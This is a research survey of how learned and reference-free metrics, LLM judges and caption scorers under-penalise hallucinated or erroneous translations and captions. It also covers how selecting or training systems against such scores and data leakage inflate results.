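Newer metrics are much better at scoring severe hallucinations. *XCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) trained a metric that scores a translation and labels each word as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. The training data included artificial hallucinations, made by replacing a translation with a random sentence or the translation of a similar source sentence, or by repeating a phrase up to ten times.

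The larger version of xCOMET, when given a reference, scored over 90% of the fully detached German–English translations below 10 out of 100. The source-only version ranked them almost as well. The table gives each method's AUROC on this collection, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | All hallucinations | Fully detached |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 0.661 |
| COMET, with a reference | 0.834 | 0.877 |
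| Translation model's own confidence | 0.830 | 0.935 |
| LASER | 0.794 | 0.912 |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 0.985 |
| COMETKiwi-XXL | 0.839 | 0.834 |
| xCOMET-XXL, source only | 0.902 | 0.959 |

COMETKiwi-XXL is a reference-free metric with the same basic architecture as xCOMET, so xCOMET's improvement over it probably comes mostly from the training. That fits the idea that earlier metrics were trained on too few terrible translations. But xCOMET's training data also included many other marked errors, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the artificial hallucinations contributed.

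Fully detached translations are also rare in languages with plenty of training data. The *XCOMET* paper cites a study that found only five hallucinations in over 100,000 translations by Microsoft's commercial system. In some languages with less data, the rate can be well above 10%.

### How much a metric deducts for an unrelated translation

AUROC measures ranking, not the size of the deductions. Zouhar and colleagues looked at the scores themselves by giving the 2022 version of COMETKiwi real translations, empty translations, fluent human-written sentences unrelated to the source, and those same sentences with their words shuffled.

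| Translation | English to German | English to Chinese | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | 0.800 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.787 |
| Empty | 0.315 | 0.319 | 0.537 | 0.467 |
| Fluent but unrelated | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.447 | 0.391 |
| Unrelated and shuffled | 0.232 | 0.325 | 0.307 | 0.385 |

The guidelines for the human ratings say that a translation that preserves none of the meaning should get zero. For German sources, COMETKiwi gave real translations 0.794 and unrelated English sentences an average of 0.447. If human graders agreed with the 0.794, they would deduct all of it for an unrelated sentence, while the metric deducts 0.347, so U would be 0.447. This is severe under-penalising, even though the metric clearly ranks the real translations higher.

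Fluency explains some of the leniency. Shuffling the words lowered the score by 0.140 for German to English and 0.101 for English to German, but made almost no difference for Chinese to English. When translating into English, an empty line scored higher than a fluent unrelated sentence. For 8 of 550 German sentences, an empty line scored higher than the real translation. Such scores look more like unpredictable behaviour on unfamiliar input than a consistent reward for fluency.

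A metric that receives only the source and the translation also has no information about which language the user asked for. A reference should provide it, but even COMET with a reference penalised the wrong language only lightly. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced Russian translations with Ukrainian ones, its average score fell from 0.853 to 0.797.

### Small errors in good translations

Earlier studies found that COMET metrics were weak at detecting wrong numbers and names. xCOMET's developers tested it by planting errors like these in English translations from Chinese and Hebrew. In the translations from Chinese, the larger model found nothing wrong in 3% of those with a changed number, 7% with a changed name, 11% with added text and 0.2% with a negation error.

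The size of the deductions was also reasonable. Changing a number or name, or adding or removing a negation, typically lowered the score by about 20 points out of 100. xCOMET learned from ratings based on counts of marked errors, converted with this formula:

score = [25 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors)] / 25

The score cannot go below zero. One major error takes off 20 points out of 100 (5/25), and one critical error takes off 40. The typical deduction is therefore about right if a human grader would call these errors major, but about half what it should be if the grader would call them critical, as xCOMET did for most of them.

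This test was easier than ordinary use because the team planted errors only in translations where the metric had previously found none, and because the scores drew on a reference as well as the source. Errors in real translations were much harder to locate. Compared with the words professional translators had marked in those translations, the source-only version's markings had an average F1 of 0.255, which rose to 0.280 with a reference. GPT-4, prompted to mark errors, scored 0.262.

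The study by Ki and colleagues is a harder test of the source-only metrics. They had GPT-4o make eight kinds of changes to human translations from English into five languages. Five were meant to be minor and three critical. The team then scored the results with three reference-free metrics:

- xCOMET-QE, the source-only version of xCOMET.
- MetricX-QE, a learned metric that runs from 0 to 25, with lower scores for better translations.
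- BT-Score, which uses a machine translation of the text back into English and measures how similar it is to the source.

These are the average scores for Spanish.

| Change | Intended severity | xCOMET-QE | MetricX-QE (lower is better) | BT-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Minor | 0.926 | 1.832 | 0.924 |
| Different word order | Minor | 0.910 | 2.044 | 0.916 |
| Synonym | Minor | 0.882 | 3.325 | 0.925 |
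| Stronger adjective or adverb | Minor | 0.908 | 2.175 | 0.917 |
| Harmless addition | Minor | 0.904 | 2.394 | 0.920 |
| Addition that changes the meaning | Critical | 0.885 | 2.519 | 0.905 |
| Omission | Critical | 0.870 | 3.462 | 0.901 |
| Negation or opposite | Critical | 0.712 | 6.510 | 0.871 |

All three metrics gave their worst score to translations with a negation or an opposite. But xCOMET-QE scored translations with a critical addition slightly better than those with a synonym, and MetricX-QE scored them clearly better. MetricX-QE did the same in French, Tagalog and Chinese. BT-Score correctly scored the synonym better for Spanish, but by only 0.020.

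The reversed order in xCOMET-QE's scores is fragile. It occurred only in Spanish, although the French scores were just as close, at 0.845 for the synonym and 0.842 for the critical addition. In another set of xCOMET scores in the same paper, the Spanish synonym scored higher, at 0.725 compared with 0.708. The synonyms also weren't always harmless. In one French example, GPT-4o replaced "rhume des foins" (hay fever) with "rhume des prés" (roughly "meadow cold"), which is not the name of the illness, so a lower score would be justified.

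It is fairer to compare additions that changed the meaning with harmless ones. In Spanish, an addition that changed the meaning lowered xCOMET-QE's score by only 0.019 more than a harmless one, and across the five languages this difference ranged from 0.001 to 0.037. For MetricX-QE, the difference in Spanish was 0.125 on its 25-point scale. Both metrics therefore give almost the same score to a translation with a harmless extra word as to one with an extra symptom that isn't in the source. We can't calculate U because people did not score the same translations, but any competent grader would leave a larger gap between a critical error and a harmless one.

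Additions may be hard to detect because every part of the source still has a counterpart in the translation. A metric can catch the error only if it also checks for words in the translation that have no counterpart in the source. A negation, by contrast, contradicts something in the source. Jing and colleagues found a similar pattern in summaries, where both GPT-4 and a small checking model deducted less for unsupported additions than for contradictions.

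Ki and colleagues propose a different method, AskQE, based on questions about the source. A language model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the translation after it has been machine-translated back into English, and the score measures how well the answers match. In one example, the source gives the genome size of coronaviruses as 26.4 to 31.7 kilobases, but a faulty translation gives only the upper figure. Asked for the lower limit, the model answers 26.4 from the source and 31.7 from the translation.

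This method makes errors easier for users to understand, but it has the same weakness with additions. In one set of results, the average overlap between answers was 0.814 for harmless additions and 0.809 for critical ones, compared with 0.475 for negations and opposites. The questions come from the source, so few will cover content found only in the translation.

AskQE did better than the other metrics in a simulation where each metric had to accept real biomedical translations with at most minor errors and reject the rest. AskQE was right 76% of the time, BT-Score 69%, xCOMET-QE 64% and MetricX-QE 60%. The cut-offs came from automatically grouping each metric's scores, not from human decisions, so a badly placed cut-off may explain some of the gap.

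### Flawed translations with top scores

Researchers usually validate a metric by pooling translations of many different sentences and correlating the metric's scores with human scores. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make a metric look better than it is. The study used translations from the 2022 and 2023 rounds of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Experts had marked every error in these translations, and found none in 19% to 63% of them, depending on the languages and type of text.

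The table gives rank correlations with the human scores for translations from English to German.

| Metric | All translations together | Translations of the same sentence | Same sentence, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL, with a reference | 0.716 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.292 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.504 | 0.456 | 0.327 |
| COMET, with a reference | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |

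The correlations fall sharply when the translations compared are of the same sentence, and fall again when none of them has a major error. Some of the second drop is inevitable, because many good translations have identical human scores and can't be ranked against each other. The reference-free metrics did about as well as the reference-based ones on the harder comparisons, so the lack of a reference doesn't seem to be the main problem.

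Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether metrics could recognise a translation with no errors, which should score at least 0.99 out of 1. Nine of the 15 metrics scored such translations lower. This doesn't in itself mean that those metrics deduct too much for errors.

Giving full marks to a translation with errors is more worrying. MaTESe, which labels the faulty parts of a translation, gave full marks to many of the flawless translations but also to many flawed ones. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors, had the best overall balance, but it often found no errors in GPT-4's translations where human experts had marked some. This may be the same self-preference that other LLM judges show.

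All of these translation metrics except AskQE date from 2024 or earlier. LLM judges have improved since then. In the study by Popov and colleagues, the leading judges found more of the major errors than an additional human expert did, but they are far larger and more expensive than most of the metrics here.

### Captions with one wrong word

CLIPScore initially seemed good at detecting small errors. Hessel and colleagues tested it on FOIL, a collection of captions in which one noun is wrong, such as "motorcycle" instead of "bicycle". For 32,000 images, they compared the scores of a correct caption and a faulty one. CLIPScore scored the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time without using a reference caption. With one reference, the figure was 66.5% for BLEU-4, which counts shared phrases, and 91.0% for a version of CLIPScore that uses references. People get about 92% right on a similar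 task in which they see one caption at a time.

Two years later, Ahmadi and Agrawal found that CLIPScore was close to chance on a different set of small errors. They had an image model answer questions about photographs. For each wrong answer, they used a language model to write two captions, one from the question and the wrong answer, such as "The color of the grass is green", and one from the question and the right answer. This gave 38,383 pairs of captions that differed only slightly.

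CLIPScore failed to score the correct caption above the wrong one in 46.3% of the pairs. Two other reference-free metrics, UMIC and PAC-S, failed in 46.0% and 46.8% of pairs. People chose the wrong caption in 15.4% of a sample of 2,000 pairs.

The two results probably differ because they involve different kinds of errors. FOIL swaps one object for another, while many of the later captions concern colours, numbers or times. Ahmadi and Agrawal grouped captions by type of question. CLIPScore averaged 0.108 higher for correct captions than for incorrect ones on questions about animals, and 0.104 higher on sports. The gap was only 0.012 on colours, and incorrect captions scored slightly higher on questions that began "how many". These averages compare captions for different photos, so they are only a rough guide.

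The wrong answers in the later study are also real model mistakes, so they tend to be plausible for the photo, while the artificial swaps in older collections may be easier to spot. But the new captions are noisier. In a sample of 100 supposedly wrong answers, 10 were right, and crowd workers found faults in 255 of 2,000 converted captions. Some of the metrics' apparent failures are therefore due to faulty data, but people faced the same noise and still did far better.

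In another experiment, Ahmadi and Agrawal replaced the right answer with a plausible false one, with the name of an object in the photo, or with a random answer. For a photo of a giraffe on brown grass, using the object's name produced "The color of the grass is giraffe." CLIPScore gave this caption 0.736 and the true one 0.405. The average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, show the same problem.

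| Caption | CLIPScore | UMIC | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.501 | 0.487 | 0.576 |
| Plausible but false | 0.474 | 0.242 | 0.527 |
| Names an object in the photo, but makes no sense | 0.526 | 0.354 | 0.601 |
| Random answer | 0.458 | 0.275 | 0.522 |

On average, CLIPScore and PAC-S scored the nonsense captions higher than the true ones, apparently because they reward any mention of something visible. UMIC did not score the nonsense captions higher, and it scored plausible false captions much lower than true ones. This may be because its developers trained it to tell correct captions from similar incorrect ones. But UMIC was no better than the others at detecting the image model's real mistakes, so this training may not help with other kinds of errors.

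All three metrics handled negation poorly. A caption that stated the opposite of the truth scored higher than the correct caption in 41% to 44% of cases.

Fluent wording can't explain CLIPScore's leniency, because the metric often fails to distinguish a sentence from a jumble of its words. When the team shuffled the words of correct captions, CLIPScore failed to score the original higher in 34% of cases and PAC-S in 43%. UMIC failed in only 9% of cases, so it is much more sensitive to sentence structure, yet it missed the small factual errors about as often as CLIPScore did.

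CLIPScore rises when captions correctly name more of the objects in a photo. The average score was 0.449 for one object, 0.512 for two and 0.561 for three. Naming more correct objects arguably makes a caption better, but the gain in score could hide the penalty for naming an object that isn't there.

### Scoring each object separately

Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, found signs that CLIPScore under-penalises hallucinated objects. In their test, the metric had to pick the one caption that described only what was in the image. CLIPScore chose correctly 12% to 23% of the time, depending on the set of images, and tended to choose captions with extra objects. For a photo of a woman and two children playing with a tennis racquet in the street, it picked a caption that added a car and a chair.

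Their solution, F-CLIPScore, scores the whole caption and then each of its N nouns separately, and takes the average:

F-CLIPScore = [CLIPScore(caption) + CLIPScore(noun 1) + … + CLIPScore(noun N)] / (N + 1)

If the photo has no chair, the word "chair" gets its own low score, which lowers the average. With the same CLIP model and no further training, accuracy rose to 62% on two sets of images and 47% on the third. CLIP's representation of the image must therefore have contained much of the information needed to reject the extra objects, but comparing it with the whole caption did not reveal that information.

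Training CLIP on similar captions with false objects worked even better, raising ordinary CLIPScore's accuracy to between 84% and 89%. This supports the idea that models need to learn from captions that are nearly right. But the training and test captions came from the same benchmark, and Oh and Hwang noticed that the retrained model tended to make a different mistake, choosing captions in which the objects had changed. For the tennis photo, it picked one about a woman and two dogs playing with a frisbee in a park.

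F-CLIPScore also under-penalises some errors, because the terms it adds cover only nouns. Suppose a caption with three nouns gives the wrong colour for a car, and this lowers its CLIPScore from 0.75 to 0.71. The scores for the separate nouns stay the same, so F-CLIPScore falls by a quarter as much, 0.01. Adding the noun scores makes the metric better at detecting false objects, but it deducts even less than CLIPScore for a wrong colour, number or negation.

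## What happens when systems are selected by a reference-free score

Developers also use scores to choose which text a user sees. In reranking, a system generates several candidates for the same input and returns the one that a metric scores highest. Reference-free metrics suit this purpose because no correct translation is available for comparison when a user requests one. Whether developers use the score for reranking or as a training reward, errors that the metric fails to detect can reach readers.

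### A metric as a translation system

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that researchers should not use reference-free metrics to measure progress in translation or summarisation. They start from how a translation system works. It has a function θ(x, y) that rates an output y for an input x, and a search procedure that looks for the output with the highest rating. A reference-free metric M(x, y) takes the same two inputs and also returns a number. Anyone can therefore put the metric in place of θ and search for its favourite output:

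g(x) = the y for which M(x, y) is highest

By definition, no translation can score higher on the metric than g(x). Systems that write like g(x) will tend to score well, and a translation that is better than g(x) may lose points for being different. Researchers who try to raise the score would therefore make their systems more like the metric's underlying model and less like a good human translator.

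Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with Prism-src, which scores a translation by its average log-probability given the source, according to a translation model. In one example, the German source says that a man isn't ill and just has a bad hangover, using the word "Kater", which can also mean "cat". The human reference is correct and scores −1.6, but the mistranslation "he has only one powerful cat" scores higher, at −0.4. If these are natural logarithms, the model gave each token a typical probability of about 0.67 in the mistranslation and 0.20 in the reference.

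The two translations also differ in other words, and the reference, "he only has quite a hangover", is awkward English, so the word "cat" may not explain the whole gap in scores. In a second example with the same pattern, the literal translation "with man and mouse" scored −0.4 and the reference −4.8, although "Mit Mann und Maus" is an idiom for using all available means.

### What the experiments found

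Deutsch and colleagues searched for high-scoring outputs under three metrics. For Prism-src, they generated translations with the metric's own translation model. For COMET-QE, they reranked candidates from a strong 2019 translation system. For QuestEval, which checks summaries with questions and answers, they built each summary by repeatedly adding whichever sentence of the article raised the score most.

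Outputs selected by a reference-free score beat those of every real system in the comparison on that score, often by a wide margin. In German-to-English translation, the best competition entry had a COMET-QE score of 0.347, and reranking reached 0.478. But metrics that compare texts with a human reference often rated the same outputs average or worse. On one collection of articles, the summaries chosen for QuestEval were among the worst by ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs.

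The metrics also scored many ordinary systems above the human references. Only one German–English system had a lower Prism-src score than the reference, and nearly all the summarisation models scored higher than the references on QuestEval. COMET-QE showed less of this bias, perhaps because its training data included ratings of human translations.

Deutsch and colleagues also treated the output that each metric scored highest as the reference and measured how similar every system's output was to it. The average correlation between this similarity and the metric's own score was 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. They conclude that scoring a system with one of these metrics is roughly the same as comparing its output with the one the metric scores highest.

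That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Good translations tend to resemble one another, so a better system's output would usually be closer to any decent translation, including the one the metric scores highest. The correlation could therefore be high even if the metric were not biased for or against any system. Nobody graded the optimised outputs by hand, because a fair comparison would have meant regrading all the other systems too.

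### How far the argument holds

The first step of the argument also applies to LLM judges, since a judge that sees only the task and the answer can choose among answers, and developers now use judges this way. It is less clear that the text a judge scores highest is the one its own model would write. Prism-src uses the same probabilities to write and to score, whereas an LLM judge grades a finished text under separate instructions and may detect a mistake that it would have made itself. Self-preference bias suggests that what a judge scores highly and what its model would write do overlap, but only partly.

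LLM judges may, like Prism-src, favour literal translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) considers two explanations for its reference-free judge's rankings. The judge may score polished translations above first drafts, or it may score corrected machine translations, which stay close to the structure of the source, more leniently than freer translations written from scratch. The team had no human scores to decide between these explanations.

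Every metric has an output that it scores highest, but this is also harmless if the metric is accurate, because a perfect metric would give its highest score to a perfect translation. The formal argument therefore shows that the metric's quality sets a limit, but not how low that limit is. Ito and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Agrawal, Foster and others, which suggests that a translation model used as a metric can correctly rank systems better than itself. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if that study found no sign that it distorted the rankings.

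Their argument also assumes that human references are better than machine output, which was a safer assumption in 2019 than it is now. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs in the 2025 WMT translation competition. A metric that scores a machine translation above a human one may therefore be right, but not when the machine translation contains an error such as "cat" for "hangover".

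### Why the winner's score is too high

Even an unbiased metric overstates the quality of the candidate it selects. Some candidates score higher than they should by chance, and the more candidates there are, the more inflated the top score is likely to be.

Suppose a system's translations have an average quality of 80 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 3. The metric's score is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 4, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If quality and error are normally distributed and the metric selects the highest-scoring of N translations, that translation's expected score is 80 + 5a, where a is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Quality accounts for only 9/25, or 36%, of the variance in the scores, so the selected translation's expected quality is 80 + 0.36 × 5a = 80 + 1.8a.

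| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 87.1 | 82.6 | 4.6 |
| 32 | 90.3 | 83.7 | 6.6 |
| 128 | 93.0 | 84.7 | 8.3 |

Selection improves the translations here, but the score rises almost three times as fast as the quality. In *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025), scores were still rising at 32 candidates. These scores were automatic, so some of the increase may also have come without a matching gain in quality.

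Selecting by a metric may not improve quality at all on errors that the metric scores wrongly. Suppose each candidate independently has a one in ten chance of containing the cat. The table shows how often the selected candidate would contain it.

| How the metric scores the cat | 1 candidate | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below every correct version | 10% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
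| No differently | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Above every correct version | 10% | 57% | 97% |

The last row is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, the chance that at least one of the N candidates contains the cat. Selecting with a metric that can't detect an error leaves the error as common as before for any N, while selecting with one that scores the error above the truth, as Prism-src did, makes it far more common.

### What human graders think of the winners

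Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had human raters evaluate translations selected by metrics. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 128 candidate translations of each text, and various metrics chose among them. For comparison, the model also wrote one translation by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. The raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs.

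Selecting translations with CometKiwi23-XXL, a reference-free metric, raised the average score on that metric from 76.8 to 85.5 and on XCOMET-XXL, a different metric, from 82.3 to 86.6. But human raters generally found that selecting with any single metric was no better than greedy decoding. They judged the translations chosen by MetricX-QE to be worse, although six other metrics scored them higher. Checking with a second metric is therefore little protection if the two metrics have similar faults.

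Accuracy fell for most language pairs. The drop is especially clear in customer reviews translated from Chinese into English. The table gives the average penalty from human raters, where lower is better.

| Type of error | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX-QE | Chosen by CometKiwi23-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy | 1.23 | 2.20 | 1.92 |
| Other | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
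| Total | 2.28 | 2.71 | 2.62 |

The selected translations read better but were less accurate. This result comes from a small sample with one rater per translation, and the trade-off differed for some other types of text. Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected by a metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from fluency, and that because modern language models are already fluent, the loss of accuracy now outweighs any remaining gain.

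Newer LLM judges seem to be better selectors than trained metrics. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) took about 200 English passages for each of two languages and sampled eight competition translations of each. The judges compared the translations in pairs, in both orders and without a reference, and the translation with the best record was selected. The table shows how often each method picked the translation that human graders scored highest.

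| Method | Into Chinese | Into Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | about 12.5% | about 12.5% |
| COMET-Kiwi-22 | 15.2% | 11.0% |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.2% | 36.0% |

The judges had a large advantage in Russian and a small one in Chinese, though they ranked the full set of eight much better in both languages. Noise in the human scores limits how well any method can do. Different WMT graders' scores for the same texts had an average correlation of only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian. Some of the competing systems had also used similar metrics in training or reranking, so the remaining differences between systems may be mostly ones those metrics can't detect.

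### Training a system to score well

Shy-hunyuan-MT, an entry in a translation competition, used two training rewards, the metric XCOMET-XXL and grades from an LLM judge based on DeepSeek-V3. In August 2025, the competition's automatic ranking put it first in every language pair but one. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that this ranking might favour systems that had used metrics to choose their output.

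The human results came out in November. Graders put Shy-hunyuan-MT level with the leaders in Italian and Korean, but well behind in several other languages. In Icelandic it scored 63.2 out of 100, compared with 77.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in Estonian 70.3 compared with 78.8. The organisers suggest that its training rewards may be the reason. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking. There was no version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without these rewards for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

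The gap was far larger in Egyptian Arabic, where human graders scored Shy-hunyuan-MT at 3.2 and GPT-4.1 at 77.0. The automatic ranking had put Shy-hunyuan-MT first and GPT-4.1 well below it. Many systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, which probably explains the low score. The organisers note that reference-free metrics would probably fail to detect this error.

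Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best entry in ten language pairs among systems that met the competition's limits on size and openness. Training against a score can therefore improve a system while also exaggerating its ranking.

### Whether a reference solves the problem

A metric is harder to exploit when the organisers keep the reference translation hidden, because entrants can't calculate each candidate's final score and submit the highest-scoring one. But the WMT25 automatic ranking still put Shy-hunyuan-MT first, even though it included two metrics that normally use a human reference. One of those metrics, XCOMET-XL, is a smaller model from the same family as the metric that Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had used as a reward.

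Developers can also optimise for a reference-based metric without having the reference. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system scores each candidate translation against all the others, as if they were correct, and keeps the one with the highest average score. If many candidates contain the same invented detail, a candidate that includes it is likely to be chosen.

In an example from Kovacs and colleagues, a Chinese shopper asks whether a parcel has been sent, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out that afternoon. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet. A human rater gave this version 11 penalty points and the greedy translation 1. Both metrics scored the wrong version higher even when they had a human reference, although for XCOMET-XXL the difference was only 1.000 against 0.999. CometKiwi23-XXL,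 which had no reference, scored the greedy translation higher, at 0.83 against 0.70.

References may also contain machine biases. WMT (2026) announced that any references in its 2026 evaluation task would be machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed. Comparing a system with such a reference could bring back some of the bias towards similar systems that Deutsch and colleagues describe.

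### The case for quality estimation

Some human evaluations support the use of quality estimation, the older name for reference-free scoring in translation. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) trained a translation model on preferences from a quality-estimation model, and human evaluation confirmed that its translations improved. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Human raters found these translations significantly better than greedy ones. Different metrics tend to have different faults, so a candidate that scores well because of one metric's fault will usually rank lower on the others. The best combination in the human test included metrics that compared the candidates with one another, so it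 was not purely reference-free.

Another option is to check the result with a different kind of evaluator. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) reranks translations with metrics from the COMET family and checks the results with an LLM-based metric. In *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere evaluates its model with GPT-5.6 Sol and no references, arguing that trained metrics no longer track human ratings well. The judge scores accuracy and fluency separately, and the final score is their average, so a mistranslation that loses 20 points for accuracy and none for fluency lowers the final score by only 10.

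Deutsch and colleagues also support keeping reference-free metrics, which they recommend for diagnosing how a model behaves and for flagging translations that a person should correct. They accept that a reference has no obvious benefit for some questions, such as whether a summary is faithful to its document, and they offer no alternative that avoids the bias in those cases.

### A competition in which entrants could calculate part of the score

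The problem arose in a 2026 competition on answering questions from given passages. The official score was the harmonic mean of three measures, two of which used a reference answer. The third, a faithfulness score, needed only the passages and the answer, so entrants could calculate it before submitting.

*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets et al., 2026) describes a system in which seven language models each answered the question, GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the system submitted the highest-scoring answer. It came first of 26 teams with 0.783, compared with 0.639 for the organisers' best baseline. Part of this lead did not come from selection, because 97 of the 507 questions came with no passages, and a fixed reply of "I don't have an answer" received full marks on those.

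The selected answers scored 0.98 for faithfulness on the team's own judge. Their official score was 0.93, still above the best single model's 0.90. The drop may have occurred because the selected answers got lucky scores from the team's judge, because the official judge was stricter, or both. Bondarenko and colleagues say they can't tell whether choosing answers by such a score improves them or partly leaks the metric into the system.

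The team's comparison with random selection partly answers this. On the 285 questions that the passages could answer, choosing by faithfulness instead of at random raised the faithfulness score from 0.922 to 0.998 and the combined score from 0.760 to 0.785. If only faithfulness had risen, the combined score would have reached about 0.776. So the other two measures must also have improved slightly, which is some evidence that the answers really got better. But about two-thirds of the combined gain came from faithfulness, the measure the team had selected for. These also seem to be the team's own scores, since the official faithfulness scores were lower.

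Selection worked less well on questions too vague to answer, where the selected answers scored 0.367 and the best single model scored 0.381. Bondarenko and colleagues attribute this to the judge sometimes choosing confident answers over requests for clarification. One user asked when "the season" of *Grey's Anatomy* began and ended, and the passages covered several seasons. The system listed dates for several of them instead of asking which one the user meant.

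## How data leakage and memorised references distort the results

Data leakage occurs when a model's training data includes test items, references or human ratings. This can happen because developers train language models on text from the web, which contains many published test sets. Reiter lists data leakage among the main problems in evaluating current models, because a model may have memorised the test.

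What leakage does to the results depends on which model learned what.

| What happened in training | What it distorts | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| The tested system saw the references | The system's score | Too high |
| The judge saw the references or human ratings | The judge's measured accuracy | Too high |
| A learned metric trained on ratings of the test texts | The metric's agreement with people | Too high |
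| The tested system learned from text by the judge or a related model | The system's score compared with other systems' | Too high |

When an evaluator has memorised the test data, its results understate how much it under-penalises hallucinations. For example, a judge that saw the minutes of a board meeting in training may deduct the right amount when a summary gives the wrong day. It could not do this for a meeting whose minutes it has never seen, so a test that used only published minutes would wrongly suggest that the judge deducts enough.

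### Systems that have memorised the references

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Multiple References Era*, reported a suspicious result in Japanese-to-Chinese translation. They fine-tuned Bloomz, an openly available language model, and tested it on Flores, a public test set that earlier research had found in Bloomz's training data. Bloomz scored 7 points higher than a strong dedicated translation model on spBLEU, a version of BLEU, but the two were almost level on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares meaning.

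Zeng and colleagues trained their own translation model on the test set to see whether a leak could produce such a gap. They also had GPT-3.5 write a larger set of references and scored every system against it.

| System | spBLEU, one reference | spBLEU, many references | BLEURT, one reference | BLEURT, many references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz | 34.46 | 49.05 | 69.33 | 73.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.94 | 52.37 | 68.45 | 74.16 |
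| Translation model | 27.05 | 52.76 | 69.18 | 74.41 |
| Same model, trained on the test set | 35.86 | 53.08 | 71.70 | 75.73 |

The deliberate leak raised spBLEU by 8.81 points with one reference but by only 0.32 with many references. A system that has memorised one wording gains little when many other wordings count as correct. GPT-3.5's own jump in score is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 wrote the extra references.

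The leak raised BLEURT scores by 2.52 points with one reference and still raised them by 1.32 with many. Zeng and colleagues see this as a weakness of learned metrics. But some of the gain may be real, since a model trained on human translations of these sentences probably does translate them better. In that case the score is accurate for these translations and misleading only as a guide to how the system will translate new sentences.

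Word matching can also score a wrong translation above a correct one when a system has partly memorised the reference. Suppose the reference is "The board met on Tuesday and approved the budget". The system might write "The board met on Thursday and approved the budget", which shares six of the reference's eight pairs of neighbouring words. The correct translation "On Tuesday, board members met and passed the budget" shares only two.

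Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of leakage under much tighter control. They found that their training data, which came from public collections, already contained about 10% of their test examples, and they removed these from the test sets. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, mixing in test examples from the 2023 WMT translation competition at various points. Some models saw each source sentence with its reference, while others saw only the sources or only the references.

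Leaking the source and reference together raised BLEU by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. Leaking only one of them had small and inconsistent effects.

The leaked examples are also good training material, so they might have made the models better at translation in general. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the models on the 2024 competition's test, which was not in any model's training data. Models trained on full leaked pairs improved by up to 26 BLEU points more on the leaked test than on the clean one. For models trained on only the leaked sources or only the leaked references, the difference was negligible. Scores from MetricX, a learned metric, showed a similar pattern.

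The effect also depended on how the examples appeared in training. A leak early in training produced a large jump in scores that mostly faded, while examples spread evenly through training had the largest lasting effect. Sources and references that appeared separately still inflated scores more than references alone, which matters because test sets often keep the two in separate files. In three languages that were almost absent from the training data, including Yoruba, even 100 copies of the test made no real difference.

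Kocyigit and colleagues ran each condition only once, and their models are far smaller than today's leading ones. The larger model was more sensitive to leakage, but they caution that this trend may not continue.

### Judges that have memorised the answers

A judge may have memorised references too. If it has, a supposedly reference-free test contains a hidden reference, because the judge can compare a translation with the memorised one. The judge may also have memorised human ratings, which it could repeat instead of assessing the translation.

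Nobody seems to have measured how much a memorised reference helps a judge, so the effect is inferred from related findings. Kocyigit and colleagues showed that models can memorise translations, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were much more accurate when the prompt included a correct reference. However, a judge may use a memorised reference less effectively than one in its prompt.

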